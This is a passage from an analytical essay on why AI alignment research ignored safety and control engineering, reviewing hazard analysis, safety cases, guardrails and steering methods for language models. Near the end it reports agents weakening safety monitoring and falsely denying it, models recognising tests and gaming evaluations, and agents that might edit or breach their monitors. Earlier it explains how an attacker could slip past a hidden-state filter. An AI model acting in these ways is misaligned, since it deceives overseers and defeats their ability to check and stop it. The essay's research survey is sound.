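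Alignment researchers have faced much blunter dismissal. Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently most academics considered them "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of language models, compared the suspicion to what people feel towards someone trying to recruit them to a religion.

A systems safety engineer who also campaigns about catastrophic risks from AI faults both safety professionals and alignment researchers. In this engineer's experience, many safety professionals assume that their methods will carry over to AI unchanged, or refuse to take AI risk seriously. Alignment researchers rightly reject that assumption, but some then dismiss everything the engineers know about assurance. When the engineer talked to AI organisations, they were seriously sceptical that system safety applied to their work. This is one person's account, but it describes people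 who had heard of the methods and doubted them, which a reference list can't show.

At least some AI companies have looked at the methods. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), a long report written largely at Google DeepMind, has a section on safety engineering that covers FMEA and unsafe control actions.

Such doubts can harden through what sociologists call boundary-work. Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, argued that scientists draw lines around their field to win authority and careers, to deny them to rivals, and to keep politicians out. One of his examples was the Victorian physicist John Tyndall, who stressed how useful science was when he compared it with religion, but how theoretical it was when he compared it with engineering.

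Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that defining AI safety as a branch of safety engineering excludes philosophical arguments about advanced AI and proposals to license large models, while limiting it to catastrophes excludes bias and privacy. Either choice affects who gets funding and whom politicians consult.

Boundary-work is hard to prove, because a researcher who avoids a rival field and one who has never heard of it both fail to cite it. McCarthy's account is unusual because he admitted his motive. Doubt can also result from separation. In Field's survey, 63% of the experts had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name, and the people who knew least about such ideas were the least worried. Not having read the arguments may explain their lack of worry, or may result from it.

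### People who crossed

The historian Peter Galison studied how groups with different methods and beliefs work together. The physicists and engineers who built radar during the Second World War, for example, developed a simplified common language for what they needed from each other, much as traders from different countries do. Galison called such places trading zones.

The fields seem to have been less separate at the University of California, Berkeley, which has a single department for electrical engineering and computer science. Claire Tomlin, a control theorist who has chaired the department, developed tools for reachability analysis. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Claire J. Tomlin*, she applied them to aircraft collision avoidance with NASA, Honeywell and Boeing. Stuart Russell, who belongs to the same department, founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI)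 in 2016 to work on alignment. CHAI's *Our People* also lists two of the department's roboticists, Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan.

Jaime Fisac came to Berkeley as a control student in 2013, three years before CHAI was founded. An interview on Digital Podcast describes him as working with Tomlin, Dragan and Shankar Sastry, who had co-written a textbook on adaptive control. He could therefore move into alignment without changing university or giving up his subject. According to CHAI's *Jaime Fernandez Fisac*, he hoped that making robots safe in the short term would help with the long-term problem.

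*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) shows what this kind of contact can produce. Fisac and Gates wrote it with colleagues including Sastry, Dragan and two psychologists. In a simulated kitchen, a robot helps a person cook but doesn't know which of four recipes the person has in mind. If the robot assumes the person is acting as though the robot already knew the recipe, they make the right dish 46% of the time. If the person chooses actions that reveal the recipe, and the robot expects this, they succeed 97% of the time. The US Navy, the US Air Force and CHAI funded the work.

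However, a citation count would probably miss this link between the fields, because Sastry brought knowledge of control to the project directly rather than through cited work. Apart from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and some other AI papers, the reference list is mostly psychology and game theory.

Tomlin combined reachability with machine learning so that, for instance, a small drone could learn to fly better without leaving its safe set. This work connects control with machine learning, but not necessarily with alignment, and CHAI does not list her among its faculty.

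Sharing a campus isn't enough to bring fields together, either. Tomlin taught at Stanford from 1998 to 2007, according to CITRIS's *Claire Tomlin*. Abbeel and Ng were there in 2004, when they published their paper on apprenticeship learning without citing Kalman. Training under the same adviser doesn't guarantee a connection either. Dobbe, like Fisac, took his doctorate with Tomlin at Berkeley, but he became a critic of AI safety research instead of joining CHAI.

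Fisac later helped run the programme of IASEAI, a conference on safe and ethical AI. Some of the experts interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) liked such meetings but found the opportunities to connect superficial. They were talking about research on human behaviour, not engineering, but the obstacle they described was finding the right people rather than disagreeing about what mattered.

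### Perhaps there is little to explain

Specialists mostly read work in their own field, and they sometimes miss even its classics. McCarthy once asked a panel of AI pioneers who had read Alan Turing's 1950 paper on machine intelligence early in their work, and none of them had. Since they missed Turing's paper, it is not surprising that later AI researchers overlooked a chemical engineer at MIT.

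Watermarking and machine learning researchers reinvented each other's attacks for years, even though both groups worked on problems that already existed, neither depended on an unusual donor, and neither thought the other's problem was imaginary. Two fields can therefore stay apart without a distant time horizon, separate philanthropy or mutual doubt, although any of these could make the separation worse.

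The same thing happens even between closely related fields. Transformer reports that researchers in language processing accuse newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks work inside, of reinventing existing methods. Both groups study the same models with the same mathematics.

Alignment researchers ignored some outside fields more than others. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" cites more econometrics than control theory, although its example of a cleaning robot has more to do with control. Ordinary specialisation could explain why the paper rarely cites either field, but not why it cites the more distant one more often. Two or three references either way could reverse that ranking, so it is only weak evidence of some further cause.

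Money, careers and forums are the hardest explanations to separate, because alignment researchers acquired all three at roughly the same time. Fisac's case at Berkeley can't separate them either, since he had a shared department, shared supervisors and mixed funding all at once. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh propose an anthropological study of whether safety and ethics researchers disagree about values or have merely inherited different disciplines. A similar study could compare alignment researchers who hold engineering degrees with colleagues who have the same employer and grants but trained in computer science. If the engineers cite far more control theory, training matters more than money or forums.

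## Do the engineers' methods work on general-purpose AI?

Some engineers think alignment researchers are working on the wrong problem. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) call aligning opaque AI models "an intractable problem" and want people to stop trying. They distinguish "safe AI", which means making the model itself trustworthy, from "safe use of AI", which means building a safe system around an untrusted model.

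### Safe AI or safe use of AI

Bloomfield and Rushby arrange systems by how much of the work AI does. In a self-driving car, AI recognises the road and ordinary software does much of the rest, so a separate guard can check the AI's output, as in Simplex. In a logistics system built for one purpose, engineers can still list the possible harms and work out how dependable each part has to be. A general language model that does whatever a person at a computer might do is at the far end. Bloomfield and Rushby admit that it is hard to specify a correct result for such a system, or to check for one.

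Their approach is therefore weakest for the systems alignment researchers worry about most. In many cases, they expect the guard for a language model to be another AI, and they want it to be "diverse and demonstrably more reliable" than the model it checks. But the company with the most capable model has no better model to check it with, and Kim and colleagues found that accurate models share errors even when different companies made them.

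Bloomfield and Rushby also considered artificial general intelligence remote, because the technology of the time was "a long way from delivering" real intelligence. Results from November 2026 make that judgement hard to defend, although people can still disagree about whether they show general intelligence. That month Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's AI, Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that dates from 1859. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, also reported that public models could succeed about half the time on some tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours.

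But the proof also supports Bloomfield and Rushby's main recommendation. It was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so mathematicians could accept it without trusting Claude. The same approach doesn't work for a business plan or a medical opinion, because no program exists that can recognise a correct one.

The model's behavior matters even with a good guard. Suppose a guard stops 99% of harmful actions. If the model attempts a harmful action in one of every 10 tasks, about one task in 1,000 ends in harm. If training reduces the attempts to one in 1,000 tasks, about one task in 100,000 ends in harm. Bloomfield and Rushby are right not to rely on the lower rate alone, since nobody can prove it will last, but the improvement is still worth having.

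Roel Dobbe reaches a similar conclusion in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, a response to the first International AI Safety Report. He objects that the report confuses safety with the reliability of a model's output. A facial recognition system can work perfectly and still be used to persecute a minority. Conversely, weather forecasts for aviation are sometimes wrong, but flying is safe because forecasters update them and pilots train for sudden changes in the weather.

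Dobbe also warns of the "curse of flexibility", meaning that software, unlike a bridge limited by the strength of steel, can keep growing until nobody understands what it should do. He considers large language models the extreme case, calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron, and suggests simpler models for many safety-critical uses.

He is right that nobody can certify a model as safe for every use. But some hazards come with the model whatever it is used for. A tendency to hide mistakes, for example, would matter in both a hospital and a bank, and the engineers designing either system would want to know about it. Following his advice also means giving up more as general models improve, because a hospital that chooses a simpler model may miss diagnoses that the general one would have made.

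### Aiming the rocket

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early alignment organisation, argued in *Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory* (2016) that safety engineering leaves out a separate problem, which is how to direct a powerful AI at any chosen goal. He compared powerful AI to a Moon rocket. Safety engineers stop the rocket from exploding and keep the crew alive, but someone also has to choose a landing site, and someone has to know enough about gravity to plot a course there. Soares's institute worked on the equivalent of plotting the course. He thought much of this problem would be solved if people could reliably get a powerful AI to do something as simple as making as much diamond as possible.

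A safety filter that keeps a car from hitting a wall can't prevent it from driving to the wrong city.

The research plan that Soares drew from it looks weaker now. He thought that smarter-than-human AI might be decades away and might not resemble existing software, so he favoured abstract theory that could apply to any design. The powerful models of 2026 are neural networks, and developers direct them with instructions and human feedback. These methods are imperfect, but they work well enough for more than a billion people to use AI.

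Soares also misclassified control engineers, since most of their job is steering things towards a target. They don't always need a perfect theory of the course, because feedback can correct it on the way, but they do need to measure the right thing accurately. A thermostat that reads two degrees too high will keep a room two degrees too cold, and its display will show no error. Nobody can accurately measure what people want from an AI, and better control of the model can't make up for that.

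### Hazard analysis inside an AI company

Researchers have tried several of the engineers' methods on general-purpose AI, and hazard analysis needed the least change. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) analysed an imaginary but typical AI company whose programmers use an AI agent to write code. They based the company on real companies' public documents, and asked how people could lose the ability to limit, check, undo or stop the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm.

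Carlucci and colleagues examined the published safety policies using a method related to STPA and meant for systems at an early stage of design, which produced about 50 findings. For example, the policies named someone who could extend a model's use before an audit, but nobody who could restrict it. Carlucci and colleagues note that companies may have assigned the job without saying so publicly.

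STPA showed how a command to shut down an agent could come too late. The public documents mentioned a monitoring delay of 30 minutes, during which an agent that acts every ten seconds would take 180 actions.

A third method, the functional resonance analysis method (FRAM), looks for accidents that arise from ordinary variation in people's work. For example, managers might grant a few more exceptions, delete alerts that have never revealed a problem, and keep the same number of reviewers while the agent writes more code. Each decision is reasonable, but together they weaken every safeguard at once. Reviewers also gradually come to judge the agent's later work by its own earlier code and tests.

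The methods identify specific and plausible hazards for AI companies. Carlucci and colleagues could not check whether any of these hazards occur in practice, and they declined to rank them because there is no public data on how often they arise. They also had to drop one of FRAM's standard assumptions, that technology's performance varies little.

In an earlier paper, *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) listed ways AI could weaken each part of a simple control loop. They tried the list on an imagined intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats. They say their framework doesn't try to solve alignment, and that it is an open question whether it would work for artificial general intelligence.

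### Safety cases for real models

AI companies have gone further with safety cases by writing similar documents about models that people use. In 2025 Anthropic published a pilot report on the risk that its models would commit sabotage, such as corrupting the training data of a later model. The report was practice for a safety case that the company's policy might one day require. Anthropic called it a risk report rather than a safety case because the company was not claiming that the risk was within a limit set in advance. Safety engineers normally want such a limit, since without one it is hard to say whether a risk is low enough.

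METR (2025) reviewed the pilot, which covered nine ways that sabotage could lead to catastrophe, and agreed that the risk was low. A later review is a clearer example of what outside scrutiny can add. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, based partly on an internal survey of how people used the model. METR (2026) criticised the survey's small sample and framing, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion, but partly because of its own later tests, and called the report's evidence "inadequate to establish this".

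The process caught a weak argument about a real model, as a safety case review should. But it depends on someone asking for a review. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust that can request an outside review of the company's August 2026 report had not done so.

Some safety engineers think such documents miss the purpose of a safety case. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) complain that alignment researchers mostly argue for a model's safety once it is finished. In aerospace, they write, systems are safe because of decisions throughout development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". They would start the safety case before training and update it until the model is retired. A developer might then choose training data that limits what a model learns about weapons, instead of testing for that knowledge afterwards.

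The criticism is fair, and the remedy is partly practical. An aircraft designer can usually explain why a thicker wing spar is stronger, but an AI developer often has to train a model to find out what a change in the data does. Feakins and colleagues illustrate their approach with a case study on weapons knowledge and deceptive models, though only as a worked example on paper.

### Filters and feedback for language models

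A safety filter needs a definition of an unsafe state, which is hard to write for text. In 2024, Bajcsy and Fisac proposed defining safety by what happens to people. They separate values, which an AI should satisfy as well as it can, from critical needs, which a safety filter would never let it violate.

In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), including Bajcsy and Fisac, built and tested such a filter. Their guardrail estimates the smallest safety margin an agent will have from now on if it does its best to stay safe. Suppose a shopping agent must keep at least $2,000 in an account that holds $2,600, and a $300 bill is due next week. Buying a $500 coat would leave $2,100 today, which is above the minimum, but only $1,800 after the bill. The guardrail should therefore stop the purchase now.

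The guardrail also learns what to do instead. Many AI guardrails only refuse, but an agent that refuses to steer a fast car can cause a crash. In simulated driving, online shopping and driver assistance, the guardrail detected danger more accurately than existing guardrails, and the agents still did their tasks well. But because it learned by trial and error in the simulations, it only approximates the safe set and has no proof like the one for Simplex.

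Other researchers put the filter inside the model. A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, and for each one it computes a long list of numbers, its hidden state. In *BarrierSteer*, Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to tell the hidden states of safe answers from those of harmful ones, then used it as a control barrier function. When a state is about to cross the boundary between safe and harmful, the method moves it by the smallest amount that satisfies the barrier condition. In tests on four families of models and ten kinds of attack, attacks succeeded much less often and the models lost little of their ability. The method was 58 to 79 times faster than the closest earlier one.

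The mathematics guarantees that the state stays on the safe side of the learned boundary, but not that the boundary is in the right place. The training data labelled every token of a harmful answer as unsafe, including any harmless opening words. An attacker who finds harmful text that the classifier labels as safe can get past the filter without violating its condition.

In *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026) add a buffer that keeps text from coming arbitrarily close to the limit for toxic language. They prove that the buffer works under stated conditions, but have simulated it only on a small model.

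Ordinary feedback control has transferred too. Developers can change a model's behaviour by adding a fixed pattern to its hidden states, a method called activation steering. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (Nguyen, Vu and Nguyen, 2025) showed that popular versions of this method amount to proportional control, in which the correction is a multiple of the current error. Proportional control often leaves some error uncorrected. If a shower loses 2 degrees between adjustments and each adjustment corrects half the error, the water settles 4 degrees too cold. The standard remedy is to add a term that grows while the error lasts and another that responds to how fast the error is changing. Nguyen and colleagues added both terms to activation steering for language models and got better results than existing steering methods on several model families.

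*Deep learning from a control vantage point* (2026), a survey, treats training on human preferences as a feedback loop in which the language model is the plant (the system being controlled) and the reward model supplies the feedback. A better controller would therefore only make the language model follow the reward model's mistakes more closely.

Two papers from 2025 propose to rebuild AI safety on control theory, but neither proposal has been tried on a general-purpose model. *Out of Control* divides an AI system into ten layers, from computer hardware to society, and proposes that researchers specify which layer each safeguard controls and how it affects the others. The paper's worked example treats a model's safety score as a weighted sum of its weights plus noise. Control engineers know how to regulate such a system, but a large network is far more complex, and someone would still have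 to measure the score.

*A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies* is more abstract. It proposes general definitions of stability, robustness and sensitivity for systems that learn from data, which engineers could then adapt to particular kinds of AI. It focuses mainly on AI in vehicles and other physical systems. Shared definitions could help researchers compare methods, but the paper includes no experiment showing that they make any system safer.

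### When nobody is in charge of safety

The best recent evidence for the engineers' view that safety is a property of the whole system comes from AI researchers. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single AI agents with teams of nine copies of the same model. In each team, one copy was the project manager and divided the work among eight programmers.

One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The safety goal was to catch 95% of cases, and the budget was an average of $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 patients in the test set, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% of cases would cost at least $1,445 per patient, and the agents had to decide which goal to give up.

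Teams of agents sacrificed more safety than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, a team's detection rate for sepsis was 59 percentage points lower than a single agent's. On a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, the same model had the smallest gap of any model, at 3 points. Testing one agent on one task was therefore a poor guide to how a team would behave on another.

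Srinivasan and colleagues then tried to fix the teams. Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Neither did a group chat or telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety. Naming one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change anyone's code, worked better. The most reliable remedy combined a lead with a safety specification that the manager wrote before dividing up the work.

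| Arrangement | Extra sepsis cases caught, compared with the plain team | Share of that gain explained by testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 points | 84% |
| Group chat | 13 points (could be chance) | 74% |
| Safety specification | 15 points | 6% |
| Safety lead | 26 points | 76% |
| Specification and lead | 32 points | 62% |

The last column comes from transcripts of the agents' work. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it was missing sick patients, and try to fix it. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility. The specification seems to have worked differently, by making each agent more cautious about its own part.

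The explanation for the gap is less certain than the gap itself. Another AI model read the transcripts and labelled the agents' behaviour. On the news task, that behaviour consistently explained the gap for only one of the five models, all of which came from Anthropic.

STPA would direct an analyst to the same weakness, because the method involves identifying who controls each hazard and what they know about it. In the reactor example, the operator assumed that the network would deal with a second dose of catalyst. Srinivasan and colleagues cite research on bystanders and on the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster, but no work on hazard analysis.

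### Components that respond to oversight

Some problems with advanced AI have no close precedent in the four engineering fields. A worn bearing doesn't know that anyone is inspecting it.

All reliability testing assumes that a system behaves in the test as it will in use. This assumption fails when an AI model detects that it is being tested. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that such detection has become more common, and that dangerous abilities could therefore go unnoticed before release.

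The nearest engineering case is Volkswagen's. In 2015 US regulators revealed that software in its diesel cars recognised official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Researchers had found the discrepancy by measuring emissions on the road. But people wrote that software on purpose, and investigators could look for it in the code. A language model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, and this ability may not be located in any one part of its weights.

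A model may also take account of what its overseers know and how they judge its work. Hazard analysts are used to misleading information, but they expect it to come from faults, delays or confusion. Carlucci and colleagues point out that FRAM assumes everyone is doing their best under imperfect conditions, which would be false of an agent that adapted its behaviour to avoid being caught. The public evidence that models do this is weaker than the evidence that they recognise tests. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly exploit loopholes in evaluations, but a model can do that without planning to deceive people.

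An agent can also interfere with its monitor. In October 2026, OpenAI described two cases in which its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied it. OpenAI said the cause might be harmless over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

The Simplex safety proof allows the untrusted controller to send any command, but it assumes that the controller can't change the decision module or the backup. A coding agent may break this assumption if it has permission to edit the software that monitors it. Engineers would respond by putting the monitor on a separate computer that the agent can't reach, as chemical plants do with their shutdown systems. That is good advice for AI companies too, but an AI agent, unlike a chemical reactor, could search for security flaws in the system meant to contain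 it.
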